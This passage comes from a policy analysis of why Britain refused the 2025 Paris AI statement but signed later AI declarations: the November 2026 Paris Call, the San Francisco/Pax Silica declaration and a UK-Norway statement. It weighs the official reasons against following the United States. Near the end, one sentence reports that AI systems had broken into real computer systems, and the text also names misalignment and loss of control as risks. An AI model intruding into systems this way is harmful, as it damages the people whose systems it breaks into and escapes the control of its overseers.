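The two versions of the text also differ slightly. The Canadian copy refers to urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy adds "and verification", as does the version on the host's own page, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nothing links the addition to Britain or the other late signatories.

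The text answers almost all of Britain's 2025 security objection to the Paris declaration, since it covers every danger Kyle raised that February except ordinary crime. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on dangerous misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They also name misaligned models, growing autonomy and loss of control as risks.

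The text is also much more practical, and gives different participants different jobs:

- Governments, researchers and developers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.
- Developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even while they are still training it or using it internally.
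- Governments commit to secure channels for whistleblowers.
- All three groups commit to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents.

A strict reader could still complain that the text lacks practical clarity. The signatories set no deadlines and create no new body, and on incident reporting they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They recognise the role of an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI but don't put it in charge. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contained no shared limits on risk. Britain signed, which suggests that its standard for clarity was modest, or that it was willing to relax that standard for a text that covered security seriously.

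This case supports the official explanation better than any other. The same host produced two declarations in the same city 21 months apart, and Britain refused to sign the one that neglected security but signed the one devoted to it. The United States did not sign the security declaration, and neither did Germany or Italy, so Britain was not just following its allies.

10 Downing Street's own account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), is less helpful because it does not mention signing anything or the 2025 refusal. It reports that Burnham stressed the need to be "clear eyed" about the risks of AI, offered AISI's expertise and promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The page went online at 17:18 on 9 November, so officials may have written it before Britain's signature was settled.

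### San Francisco and a different kind of security

Six days later Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and software.

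The signatories treat economic security as fundamental to national security, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). They want to diversify suppliers and protect sensitive technologies from illicit transfer, and they define what counts as a sensitive technology. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, the security of production chains, investment hubs and resilient infrastructure. The declaration creates no legal duties.

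On paper this passes both British tests, since it centres on national security and has working groups to carry out the plans. But it deals with a different problem from the one the government described in 2025. The press statement referred to "the challenge AI poses" to national security, and Kyle then listed things that people might do with AI, or that AI might do by itself. The San Francisco signatories mainly want to protect valuable technology and its suppliers from rivals and disruption. China's Science and Technology Daily criticised the agreement in an article headlined *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

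Britain was one of seven countries that adopted the founding Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. In the Government of Lithuania's copy, *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories call trustworthy AI systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". That is close to the balance of "opportunity and security" that Number 10 had found lacking in the Paris Statement. Pax Silica is also an American project, so Britain could be expected to join whether it was following Washington or pursuing an interest of its own.

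Another Pax Silica text would better test the "opportunity" half of that phrase. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries had committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The summary does not name them. If Britain was among them, that would strengthen the case that it found the Paris text too cautious.

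The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, is perhaps the clearest example of what ministers mean by a practical text, though it is between only two countries. In it, the two governments give specific jobs to specific institutions. AISI will share testing methods with AI Norway, the two countries' cyber-security agencies will be involved, and Britain's Taskforce RAID will look for joint defence projects with Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. But the ministers only "committed to explore" these areas, and they set no dates. Two neighbours can also name their institutions far more easily than 58 countries can.

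### How much weight the test can bear

The table contains six multinational declarations besides the Paris Statement, not counting the side agreements in Paris. The official reasons correctly predict Britain's choice on four of them (Bletchley, Seoul, the Paris Declaration of November 2026 and San Francisco), but not on New Delhi or the Call for Control. A crude rule that Britain does whatever the United States does correctly predicts every choice except the one on the November declaration.

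The American rule correctly predicts Britain's choices on New Delhi and the Call for Control, which the official reasons do not, but only the official reasons correctly predict its choice on the November declaration. A lead of one case is too small a basis for preferring the American rule, especially as Britain may have stayed off the Call to save its effort for the G20. The rule's correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because allies with similar interests sign many of the same texts without coordinating, and Britain or the United States organised three of the five.

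By the time of New Delhi, Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary and Kanishka Narayan had replaced Clark as AI minister. By November 2026, Burnham was prime minister and the department that had explained the Paris refusal no longer existed. New ministers may disagree with their predecessors, so Burnham's signature is limited evidence of what Starmer's government wanted in February 2025. Britain's choice at New Delhi is better evidence because Starmer was still prime minister.

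The dangers had also become harder to dismiss. In early 2025 the French organiser of the Paris summit described catastrophic risks as science fiction. By September 2026 heads of government were writing about AI systems that had already broken into real computer systems, and in November Macron warned of "real risks to our collective security", as Stanciuc reported. Britain may have found the November text easy to sign because France now shared concerns that Britain had been raising since Bletchley. Or Burnham may have been reacting to the same incidents as everyone else, in which case his decision had little to do with the objections of 2025.

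Britain may also have learned from its refusal in Paris, which brought months of parliamentary questions and accusations of following Trump, while the Paris Statement went ahead unchanged. By 2026 the government could reasonably have decided that signing weak texts was less trouble than refusing. If so, signing in New Delhi was a change of tactics, and the government's objection to a weak text in 2025 could still have been sincere.
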